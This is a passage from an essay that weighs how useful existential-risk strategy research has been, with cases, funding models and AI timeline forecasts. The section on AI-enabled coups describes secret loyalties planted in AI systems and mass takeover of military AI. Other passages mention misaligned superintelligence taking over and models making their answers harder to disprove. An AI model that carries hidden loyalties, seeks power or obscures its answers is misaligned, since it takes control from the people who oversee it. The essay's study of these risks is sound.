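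The supporters of a public study can't control how others use it, whereas the planner in the formula can ignore what she learns. Before publishing, they should be able to name the people likely to use the study and say what each would do after each possible result. A funder could write down these predictions when she commissions the study and compare them with what people do afterwards. After a dozen studies, she would know how well she predicts other people's decisions, which FRI's experiments on beliefs can't measure.

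## What strategy research has produced

A funder who can't predict how people will use a study can look at how they used earlier ones. Max Daniel proposed a test of this kind in 2019. He expected desk research to find few further crucial considerations. He told Kristoffersson that their predictions differed, and that Convergence could prove him wrong "by delivering valuable strategy research outputs within the next few years". Kristoffersson agreed, but added that foundational research may need time.

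They did not say what would count as valuable. If a few favourable mentions were enough, Convergence would be almost certain to win. If the output had to match the discovery that AI might be an existential risk, Daniel would be. A reasonable standard lies somewhere between, and research can count against Daniel's view if it meets four conditions:

- The idea was new, or nobody had worked it out well enough to use.
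- It came mainly from desk research above the level of tactics, without inside knowledge of one organisation.
- Someone with money, staff or an audience made a different decision because of it.
- Other people would not soon have found it anyway.

The second condition follows from Daniel's exceptions. He was more optimistic about strategy research with a direct link to tactics or implementation, so a success of that kind would support his view. The fourth is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun history without the research, but it helps to know whether others were publishing similar ideas at the time. Daniel doubted a type of research, so other groups' work counts along with Convergence's.

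### Natural and human-made risks

Daniel himself named one earlier success, the finding that people create far more existential risk than nature does. A simplified version of the argument starts from the age of our species, about 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of lasting this long would have been about 2 in a billion. If the annual risk were 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 14%. The true risk is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% a century. Both groups in FRI's project put the risk from AI alone above this level, though the sceptics only slightly.

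Only a species that survived can do this calculation, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Fossils of other species help because people can count the species that died out as well as the ones that survived.

The finding easily meets the second condition, since it needs only public data and general reasoning. It probably also meets the fourth, because palaeontologists had the fossils for decades but had little reason to ask what they implied for humanity's future.

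It is harder to name a decision that changed as a result. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics as its top problems since 2016, according to the text reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026). The fossil-record study appeared in 2019, so it supported a choice 80,000 Hours had already made. The general idea that human-made risks are larger was older and may have influenced that choice, but it was one reason among several. Even this agreed success may not meet the third condition, so later research shouldn't fail the test just because nobody can trace a decision to a single paper.

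### Reports written inside a funder

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had a team that wrote "worldview investigations", long reports that each give a best guess, in numbers where possible, on a very large question, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard alignment will be. The team included Joe Carlsmith, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, according to Forethought. The reports on AI timelines total about 355,000 words, and one on whether AI would seek power has about 27,000. These reports are at the broad end of strategy research, and some of the work overlaps with framework research.

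The clearest change of plan came from a 145,000-word report on consciousness, a framework question. One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers says the report helped the funder decide to expand its animal welfare grants to fish. Research on a very broad question therefore did redirect money, though for a cause other than existential risk. The effect of the AI reports is harder to isolate because Open Philanthropy was already making grants on AI before they appeared.

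These reports are weak evidence against Daniel's view, because their authors worked in the same organisation as the grantmakers, and he had already made an exception for such work. Any success they had suggests that where a strategist works can matter as much as how broad the question is.

The reports also took a lot of work. The same grantmaker thinks that single papers of under a hundred pages usually add little to strategic understanding, because they can't address enough objections for anyone to build on them. He says he learns more from efforts that take one to five years of full-time work. His example is a series of papers by Saif Khan on the supply chain for computer chips. After five papers, the grantmaker couldn't tell whether they were making strategic progress. By about the eighth, two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the important premises and had a solid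 case for a particular set of policies.

A reader replied that research normally works this way, with small results accumulating as others criticise them. The grantmaker accepted that in principle, but said it almost never succeeds when different authors build on one another's short papers, because each new author lacks what the last one learned and didn't write down.

If he is right, "the next few years" was a short deadline. Five researchers who each need three years per investigation can finish only five investigations in that time, and some of those will fail. But Khan's papers are also full of facts about one industry, so they fit Daniel's view that strategy needs detailed knowledge at least as well as they fit Convergence's view.

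### AI-enabled coups

Davidson later co-founded Forethought with Max Dalton, William MacAskill and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. One of its main subjects has been how a small group could use AI to seize power.

Seizing a country today takes many people, and any of them can refuse to help. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, explains how AI workforces could remove this obstacle. She describes three ways for someone to gain control of enough military AI for a coup:

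- An official could have the systems trained to obey him instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems that the army uses.
- A group with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable many systems at once.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. A company that automates AI research first might pull so far ahead that it becomes richer than most governments, and governments that get their taxes from AI companies would have less reason to serve voters. Control over AI advisers and news could keep people from noticing these changes. Hadshar thinks these processes could strengthen one another.

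People have long studied tyranny, but this work identifies a new mechanism for it. Making an AI system do exactly what its owner wants lowers the risk that the system will seize power for itself, but it also makes the system more useful to an owner who wants to seize power. This finding has the main feature of a crucial consideration, because it would give someone who had been working only on obedience reason to reconsider what the system should refuse to do.

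The results are easier to trace here than in the other cases. By January 2026, extreme power concentration was second on the 80,000 Hours list, between power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, 80,000 Hours told the group that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. Forethought also says it advises staff at leading AI companies on these risks, and that its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create an AI safety venture capital firm.

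Forethought makes these claims while asking for donations, and some of the people who took up its ideas already had close ties to it. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, is a researcher at Forethought, as Qureshi notes in an interview with her. MacAskill helped found both organisations. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and has recommended Forethought to other donors. It would be stronger evidence if a government or a sceptical funder changed its mind, though these ties don't show that the ranking is wrong.

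The change in ranking has also had a limited effect on what people do. Hadshar knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on power concentration, and even fewer working on it full time, while 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Her profile advises most readers to keep power concentration in mind for now but not work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire, so most readers who accept the ranking can continue with their present work.

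Experts on extreme power concentration don't yet agree on whom to guard against. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says that some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. She presents her article as an interim overview, not a consensus. The disagreement affects even which direction policy should take, because giving a government more control over AI companies would make a coup by a company's head harder but could make a coup by a president easier.

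Other people would probably have reached some of these ideas before long. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine wrote about a related "intelligence curse", in which people lose political influence because the economy no longer needs their work. The detailed analysis of coups seems more distinctive. This case comes closest of the later ones to meeting all four conditions, but it appeared about six years after Daniel's challenge.

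### Gradual disempowerment and digital minds

People might also lose control without a coup or any AI system seeking power. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors call this gradual disempowerment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, they argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work, spending and votes, and that institutions will have less need to serve people as AI replaces them in important roles.

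Competition makes this hard to stop. A bank that hands its trading to AI outperforms banks that don't, so its rivals do the same. Later, when a board overrules its AI adviser, the company's share price falls. A failure in one part of society can spread to others, since rich companies influence governments. Eventually, people might be unable to change course even though every AI system had followed its instructions.

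The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the work, which belongs mostly to framework research because it defines a type of catastrophe that earlier plans had largely left out. The idea was only partly new, since 80,000 Hours lists related work by Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, among others. But Kulveit and his colleagues separated the worry into six claims that people can dispute one at a time, which is useful disentangling even if each claim has predecessors.

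80,000 Hours responded with an exploratory profile and now lists the subject among its emerging priorities. It is unsure how likely the danger is or what would reduce it, so it mainly recommends more research. Kulveit and his co-authors propose measuring how much influence people and AI have in each part of society, taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. A government could try any of these, but 80,000 Hours doesn't yet know which are best. A reader who works on alignment might also think that AI that really follows human intentions would help people avoid the problem.

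Strategy research has more clearly influenced what people study than what they do to reduce risk. In value-of-information terms, a framework study that has led only to another study has no value yet, though the second study may give it some.

The same list of emerging priorities includes the moral status of digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that matter in themselves. Philosophers asked this long before existential-risk research existed, but strategists can claim some credit for asking what would follow for plans about AI. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), for example, proposes to study when people could make deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a takeover. A deal works only if the system wants something people can offer and expects them to keep their word, so part of a question about values becomes one about strategy. However, a place on a list and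 a research proposal are not enough to meet the third condition.

### What Convergence went on to publish

Convergence Analysis promised, in its case for strategy research, to publish more strategic analyses. It began as a collaboration between Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain, who worked with others from 2017 to 2021. They published some of their findings on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and advised people and groups including Lionheart Ventures, an investment firm. The list of crucial questions dates from this period.

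In 2024 Convergence Analysis relaunched with about ten people and a narrower focus on AI scenarios and governance, explaining that advanced AI was now expected sooner. The group had previously argued for strategy research on existential risk as a whole. Its own model could justify focusing on one risk if it had become clear enough which risk to prioritise, but the change also moved the group towards the grounded work that Daniel favoured.

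Convergence Analysis published 20 articles in 2024, according to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. Some argued for scenario planning, which means preparing for several different futures instead of trying to forecast the most likely one. Convergence also set up a network of more than 30 AI scenario researchers and ran a conference on AI's economic effects. Bullock and others wrote about "theories of victory", accounts of what a good outcome would look like and how to reach it. They compared this to studying the endgame first in chess.

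Other publications were closer to informing research, such as the reviews of Chinese AI regulation and of rules for safety evaluations listed under *Convergence Analysis (org)*. Kristoffersson also shared a report on training data attribution, the technical study of which data caused a model to behave in a certain way. The Future of Life Foundation had commissioned the research on which the report was based.

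Convergence says its advice directly informed a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed for developers of powerful AI, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes some of its specific recommendations. If so, these are real achievements for such a small group. But other groups may have made similar recommendations, and a proposed rule does not yet bind anyone. Above all, advice on the wording of a reporting rule is tactical, so Daniel could have predicted this kind of success.

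On this evidence, Daniel's prediction has held up fairly well for Convergence. Convergence got its most definite results after it moved closer to specific policies, and none of the ideas above has redirected the field as the discovery of risk from AI once did. The prediction has held up less well for strategy research in general, because the work on AI-enabled coups is a serious counterexample. Daniel could answer that he would expect one good case in six years from a nearly exhausted field, though Convergence could reply that there was only one because very few people were looking.

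### How many people were looking

Few people have done this research, and much of it depended on a few institutions. FHI closed in 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The closure is therefore weak evidence about how useful its research was. Forethought says that the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group, and Open Philanthropy's worldview team no longer exist either. Forethought had earlier understood that Open Philanthropy had merged the worldview team into its team comparing global catastrophic risks, so some of the work may continue under another name.

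*Doing Prioritization Better* (Rethink Priorities, 2025) tries to count the people in effective altruism who compare ways of doing good. It divides their work into three types. Cause prioritisation compares whole problems, such as global health and existential risk. Within-cause prioritisation compares projects that address the same problem, such as mosquito nets and malaria vaccines. Cross-cause prioritisation compares specific projects directly, whatever problem they address. The figures below are estimates of full-time staff at ten organisations, with the last row calculated from the others.

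| Organisation | Within a cause | Between causes | Projects across causes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Five others | 33 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Share of the total | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Share without the Global Priorities Institute | 96.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

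The Global Priorities Institute did about four-fifths of the work comparing causes before it closed. If nobody has replaced its staff and the other figures haven't changed, fewer than four people at the remaining nine organisations do that work.

Rethink Priorities suspects that effective altruists are badly misallocating this effort. Specialists can gather good data and use the same measure for every option, but they may perfect a plan for the wrong problem. People who compare causes are more likely to notice a whole area that others have missed, but they may recommend one where nobody has a workable project. Comparing projects across causes can reveal one that helps in several ways, such as the food stockpile in Barrett's model once he included nuclear war, but it requires a common measure for very different benefits.

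These categories don't match the levels of research, though. The table lists every researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI as working within a cause, including anyone who studies overall strategy for AI. It does the same for all five prioritisation staff at 80,000 Hours, because the organisation had just decided to concentrate on AI. Three of them would have been listed as comparing causes if they had been classified by their earlier work. The 89% therefore includes a good deal of strategy research. Also, 51 of the 198 people in that column work at GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, which don't study existential risk.

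A reader objected in the comments that the split depends on how finely one divides the causes. If AI safety, digital minds and AI-enabled coups are separate causes, as MacAskill had suggested, comparing them is cause prioritisation. If they are all part of "AI", it is work within a cause. The authors accepted that borderline cases remain, but replied that people who compare only subjects within one area still never ask whether they should leave it. Their reply is fair, but someone deciding between strategy and tactics in AI needs a different count.

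Rethink Priorities also has an interest in the conclusion, since it employs most of the few people who compare projects across causes. It has at least applied that research to funding, by launching a fund in May 2026 that uses a model to divide donations among other funds. The model multiplies each fund's expected benefit in each of six future periods by that period's weight under a particular worldview, then adds the results.

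Which fund looks better can depend heavily on a donor's values. Suppose a health fund produces 100 units of benefit in the next five years, while an existential-risk fund produces one unit in that time and 10,000 units after the next 500 years. Someone who gives no weight to the distant period prefers the health fund by 100 to 1. If she gives it a weight of 1%, she prefers the existential-risk fund by 101 to 100. Rethink Priorities limits this effect by combining 14 worldviews, some of which ignore the far future. A donor who uses the fund is acting directly on high-level research, including its answers to disputed moral questions.

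Forethought instead works on several levels at once. Some of its 2026 research is about what character companies should give their AI systems, and could affect a product within months. In September it published a proposal to prevent "galactic anarchy" through superintelligent surveillance of space probes, which nobody will be able to carry out for a long time. Forethought planned to spend $4.1 million on about 13 staff in 2026, or $5.1 million on 16 if it raised enough.

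Forethought also employs someone to turn findings into action. For AI-enabled coups, it planned to support technical work on detecting secret loyalties, help companies add safeguards, and pass its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to continue it. Here a strategic idea produced tactical questions, as Convergence's spine describes. The example also supports Daniel's belief that strategy needs contact with the people who will use it.

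### Strategic clarity in AI governance

More strategy research has not yet produced agreement. In 2022, a scholar mapping long-term AI governance described the existing work as rich and nuanced, but found that it had not greatly increased consensus on what the field should do. He distinguished three things that people often confuse. Strategic clarity means a detailed account of the problem and a plan that follows from it. Consensus means nearly everyone shares the same plan. Coherence means only that different people's plans don't undermine one another.

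He thought the field might not need consensus. Suppose one group supports slowing all AI companies and another supports making each company's systems safer. Both can succeed even if they disagree about which matters more. But if the second group helps the most careful company move faster, the plans conflict, and the field lacks coherence as well as consensus. Counting how often plans conflict would be a better measure of progress than asking how many people agree.

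A later and larger literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, also found that the field lacked clarity about its own research programmes. It sorted the literature into work that clarifies the problem, identifies options, or recommends policies. Most research on particular questions had gone into clarifying the problem, and there was less organised literature on drafting concrete proposals.

A shortage of plans fits both the early and late phases of Convergence's S-curve, so this result doesn't show whether Convergence or Daniel is right. The review also covers only what people wrote and gives little evidence of which decisions changed as a result.

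### The papers nobody remembers

All the cases so far are ones that people remembered, which makes strategy research look more successful than it is. Forethought argues that research on neglected and important subjects has a "surprisingly strong track record", citing early work on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, recalls that 80,000 Hours recommended work on pandemics long before COVID-19 and on AI long before ChatGPT. These were good judgments, but a full track record would also include the essays from the same years that led nowhere.

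Suppose researchers write 200 strategy papers and 4 of them change an important decision. Someone who starts from the changed decisions and looks for their causes will find those 4 papers and none of the other 196. She would find the same 4 if researchers had written 20 papers or 2,000, so she can't use this method to estimate how often strategy research succeeds.

Very few people have tried to count the whole field. Jehn and colleagues (2025) considered 3,437 documents in what they call the first systematic analysis of publications on global catastrophic and existential risk, and noted how little research there had been on the field itself. Their analysis is a starting point for a proper count, but most of the documents aren't strategy research, and a list of publications doesn't show who acted on them.

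Forethought's complete output gives a fairer idea of what strategy research produces. The organisation published more than 20 papers in its first year, and in its account of its impact it links about three of them, or roughly 15%, to particular results. These are the work on coups, a paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress that influenced other entries on the 80,000 Hours list, and a paper on AI tools that informed a fellowship programme. Some of the others may prove useful later, and some of the three may have changed less than Forethought believes.

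Research can be good value even if few papers succeed. If Forethought's $4.1 million budget pays for 20 papers a year, each costs about $200,000. If only one of the 20 succeeds, its benefits have to justify the whole $4.1 million. They would if the paper made $100 million of other people's spending 4.1% more effective, assuming that the research money would otherwise have done as much good per dollar as that spending.

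Counting only visible successes can also make research look worse than it is. A funder may drop a bad project after reading a paper and never mention it, since people seldom announce what they have decided not to do. FHI's decision to wind down its work on cognitive enhancement is known mainly because Sandberg wrote a history of the institute. Much strategic thinking also stays private. *Advanced AI Governance* estimates that it covers at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because so much of that work is unpublished.

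A fairer test would choose the papers before anyone knew what became of them. A funder could list every strategy paper from 2019, draw 30 at random, and ask their authors and intended readers what changed. If none of the 30 had changed a decision, the true success rate would probably be below 10%, because at a 10% rate a sample of 30 would contain no successes only about 4% of the time. The funder could also draw 30 tactical papers and compare the two groups, which she could not do with a collection of famous examples.

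## How much time there is, and what can be left to AI

Strategy research often takes years, so whether to start it depends on how soon people must make the decisions it could improve. It also depends on whether someone else, or perhaps an AI system, could answer the question better later.

### Work to do early and work to do late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares the value of the same hour of work at different dates. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to reduce it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the main danger, that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She would have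 achieved more by waiting until she knew.

Other considerations favour an early start:

- Course setting means working out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. The sooner people correct a mistake, the more of the later work benefits.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because its holder has more years to use it.
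- Growth is work that produces more work later, such as investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an early hour of building a movement could well produce a hundred later hours, though growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.
- Serial depth matters when research has stages that can't overlap, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure of this one, since examples from business suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

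He guesses that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour spent on direction today is worth over a hundred hours of specific research today. He gives no calculation for either figure. He advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on particular risks for later decades.

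This argument supports strategy research and field-building without relying on Convergence's S-curves. It also allows for some specific research at the start, because early technical work can show whether a risk is credible, earn academic respect, or give a young movement something concrete to offer. Ord argues that such work is valuable mostly for its effect on direction and growth, which is close to Dafoe's field-building model.

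Ord's advice also relied on a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. The decade he set aside for direction and growth ended in 2024.

### When nobody knows the date

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepts Ord's considerations and adds that people don't know when they will have to face each risk. If advanced AI comes soon, fewer researchers will have worked on its safety than if it comes late. Because extra work has diminishing returns, an additional year of it does more good if AI comes soon.

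He compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead (L, for later). His first model treats today's work as having no effect on how much others do:

value of S-work ÷ value of L-work = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total useful resources that people will have put in before AI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because Cotton-Barratt assumes logarithmic returns, which make the value of extra work proportional to 1 ÷ r.

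His second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. The n and r terms then drop out, and the amount of past work on each problem, h, takes their place:

value of S-work ÷ value of L-work = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)]

Researchers at FHI supplied the estimates.

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
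| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| p(S) ÷ p(L), probability | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S) ÷ n(L), relevance of today's work | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L) ÷ r(S), total resources | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h(L) ÷ h(S), past work | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for the early case is about three times as valuable, even though that case is much less likely. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly favour paying more attention to AI that comes soon.

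"Weakly" is the right word, because combining everyone's lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The result also depends on assuming logarithmic returns. Wagner-Döbler found square-root returns in new fields, and AI safety was a new field in 2015. With square-root returns, the ratio of 10 becomes about 3.2 and the result falls to 1.0, which favours neither.

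Many forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did then, which changes one of the inputs. With the other medians held fixed, the first model favours work for the early case if that case is at least 7% as likely as the later one, and the second does if it is at least a third as likely. If the two cases are equally likely, the first model favours work for the early case by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of 3. The other inputs will have changed too, since far more people now work on AI safety, but only a large change in them would cancel this one.

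If AI comes soon, Cotton-Barratt favours direct work on safety, even if researchers have to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem only for that kind. If it comes later, today's work is useful mainly for attracting attention and people. He therefore suggests separate efforts for the two cases rather than one strategy for both. He also suspects that people avoid working on the early case because they fear looking foolish. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the choice was a good one.

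### The cost of waiting for an answer

The invented foundation can lower the risk by 0.10 points with Programme A. A strategy study that is right 80% of the time raises the expected reduction to 0.134 points, but the chance to act may disappear if the foundation waits for the study to finish. Waiting is better only if the probability of losing that chance is below 0.034 ÷ 0.134, or about 25%.

| Study | Expected result if the foundation can still act | Highest chance of losing the opportunity at which waiting pays |
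| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Strategy, right 80% of the time | 0.134 | 25% |
| Strategy, right 60% of the time | 0.108 | 7% |
| Tactics | 0.110 | 9% |
| Framework, for this decision alone | 0.104 | 4% |

If the opportunity has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, the foundation has a 19% chance of losing it within two years and a 27% chance within three. At that rate, the foundation should wait for the more accurate strategy study only if it takes two years or less, and shouldn't wait even one year for any of the other studies.

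The foundation avoids most of this loss if it continues A during the study. Suppose it has ten years of funding and the study takes two. It spends two years on A and eight on whichever programme then looks better, for an average of about 0.127. That keeps four-fifths of the study's benefit, and if the opportunity disappears early, the foundation still has what A has achieved. The argument for doing strategy research first is therefore a much stronger reason to assign the next researcher to strategy than to postpone action. The exception is a programme that might do lasting harm before the study is finished.

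Rozendal and colleagues accepted that a short deadline favours acting on one's best guess, but they were reluctant to plan as if time were short. They were very unsure when the deadline would fall, and they thought typical short-term measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance or rushing to build a respected research field, often do long-term harm. They also thought many promising strategies need a medium or long time to work and are probably still very valuable, even allowing for the chance that time runs out.

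Whether that last claim holds depends on the size of the discount. To be an equally good choice, a strategy with a 40% chance of having enough time must be worth two and a half times as much as one that works at once. Their reasons also count against planning only for an early date, but they don't show that a late one is likely.

### How far forecasters differ

When Convergence published its case in 2019, "short timelines" meant about ten to twenty years. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), citing an essay by Helen Toner, reports that many people with long timelines now expect that same range. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence fell over five years from about 50 years away to about five.

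The forecasts Ord collects still differ by almost twenty years. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for someone who started research in 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Consequence for research |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | Act on the best present guess, and study only what can change a decision within months |
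| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | Specific work on present systems, and strategy studies of a year or two |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038 | Time for most five-year investigations |
| Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Time to train people, found fields and rework basic concepts |

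The forecasts are for different events, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. A single date also hides how unsure each person is. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives a 28% chance that it happens in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. Ord's range is three to a hundred years. He argues that when informed people disagree this much, everyone should plan for the whole range instead of choosing a side. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

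Planning for the range of possible AI timelines leaves more room for slow research than one might expect. Ord puts only a one in five chance on transformative AI within five years, so a new book on existential risk, which would take about five years to have an effect, keeps 80% of its expected value. He had once thought it was too late to write another. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time.

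The same reasoning applies to the foundation, even with Kokotajlo's earlier dates. A strategy study that changed nothing until January 2033 would have a 37% chance of being in time and would be worth about 0.013 points, slightly more than the 0.010 from a tactics study that took effect at once. If the strategy study were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth 0.008, less than the tactics study, even with no deadline. In this example, the choice depends more on doubts about the quality of strategy research than on uncertainty about the date.

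A reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should still concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. The commenter puts a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also argue that early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for because the world will have changed little. They expect work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

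How long research stays useful depends heavily on how broad its question is. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will come after two more presidential elections, perhaps with different companies in the lead and a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs imports. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, advice on which official to approach, or on how one company should test its present systems, would probably be out of date, but an account of how power becomes concentrated might still hold. Late arrival therefore favours broad questions, because researchers have time to answer them and because specific answers go out of date.

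Ord thinks that governments should do much more to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much. Another reader disagrees about the specialists. This reader sees many people studying problems other than alignment on the assumption that there is plenty of time, and knows of almost no research on how to solve those problems if there isn't. The reader's best answer is to pause AI development. A successful pause would make every slow study more valuable, so whether one is possible is a strategic question worth answering soon.

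### Questions to leave for later

Even with plenty of time, people may not need to answer every question themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines the view that people need only work on alignment. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over research and compresses, say, a century of technological progress into a decade. On this view, if the resulting superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other plan will matter. If it is aligned, it can answer the remaining questions better than people could.

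MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can be left to AI. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand just before AI can do it far faster will find them only slightly sooner. But some dangers come before superintelligence. People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and they would then control the superintelligence that might have helped everyone else.

Some opportunities also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and most of the politicians and chief executives in office when superintelligence arrives will have gained their positions beforehand. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

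*Which questions can't we punt?* (that is, leave for later), another Forethought post, turns this into a rule for choosing research. It recommends concentrating on decisions that people will face before the capacity for strategy research is 100 times what it is today, even if later decisions matter more. As a rough guess, that point is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. The table below combines the post's examples with those of MacAskill and Moorhouse.

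| Subject | Needs an answer first | Can wait |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Outer space | What the next international agreements should allow, since the last major one has lasted nearly 60 years | How to divide up distant galaxies |
| Law | How to govern today's weaker systems | Laws for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| Seizures of power | Which of society's checks will stop working as AI spreads | Defences against coups that only much stronger AI would make possible |
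| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will appear before people need the deals | Exactly what a misaligned system must want in order to accept |
| Alignment | Dangers from systems short of superintelligence | Controlling a superintelligence that appears in a world otherwise like today's |

This sorts questions by when the decision will be made, not by level. The post recommends leaving many strategic questions to AI but still doing some framework research, because AI may learn to reason well with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, developing clearer concepts now would improve much of the research AI does later. Some conceptual work may also need many years of sequential thought, which Ord calls serial depth. One commenter was sceptical because such work is the slowest and the hardest to evaluate.

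Another commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* worked out how strong the rule should be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do over a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and that otherwise it will do almost none. Working on the question now is then worth about half as much as it would be without AI. If the chance is 90%, it is worth about a tenth as much. With logarithmic returns, people should still do half as much total work on such questions (or a tenth, in the 90% case) as on equally important ones that AI won't get to in time. Since one topic is often more than twice as good as another, the commenter concludes that the chance of help from AI should affect the choice but not rule questions out.

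The post's defender agreed with the arithmetic but argued that work done now matters mostly if AI help fails to arrive. Researchers should therefore ask how much they could achieve in that case, which might be more or less than usual. The defender also thought a chance above 90% was quite reasonable for some questions. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that someone would think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The commenter still thought 90% was hard to reach, because the best tools might be unavailable to outsiders, AI might improve at engineering long before philosophy, and people may need an answer early so that others have time to get used to it.

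The foundation's strategy study is worth more than its tactics study as long as there is at least a 29% chance that the answer makes a difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the foundation acts on the result, a 70% chance that it comes in time, and a 50% chance that AI would not have supplied it anyway. If these are independent, the combined chance is 28%, and the tactics study is marginally better. None of the three figures looks alarming on its own, so a planner who checked them one at a time could easily miss that the strategy study falls short.

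### Answers that are hard to check

Leaving a question to AI also assumes that people will be able to tell whether the answer is good. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that AI can rival experienced professionals at producing plausible strategic narratives and options for businesses, especially new ventures. But it may take years to find out whether a plan that looks plausible is right, and plans to prevent extinction lack even the feedback that companies get from profits.

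Ord raised a related worry in his interview with Wiblin. AI models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate. He also thought models had not yet shown they could produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. If he is right, AI will be slower to replace people in framework research than in work that advances through many small improvements. But this is one informed person's judgement of systems that are changing quickly, so it is a weak basis for a ten-year plan.

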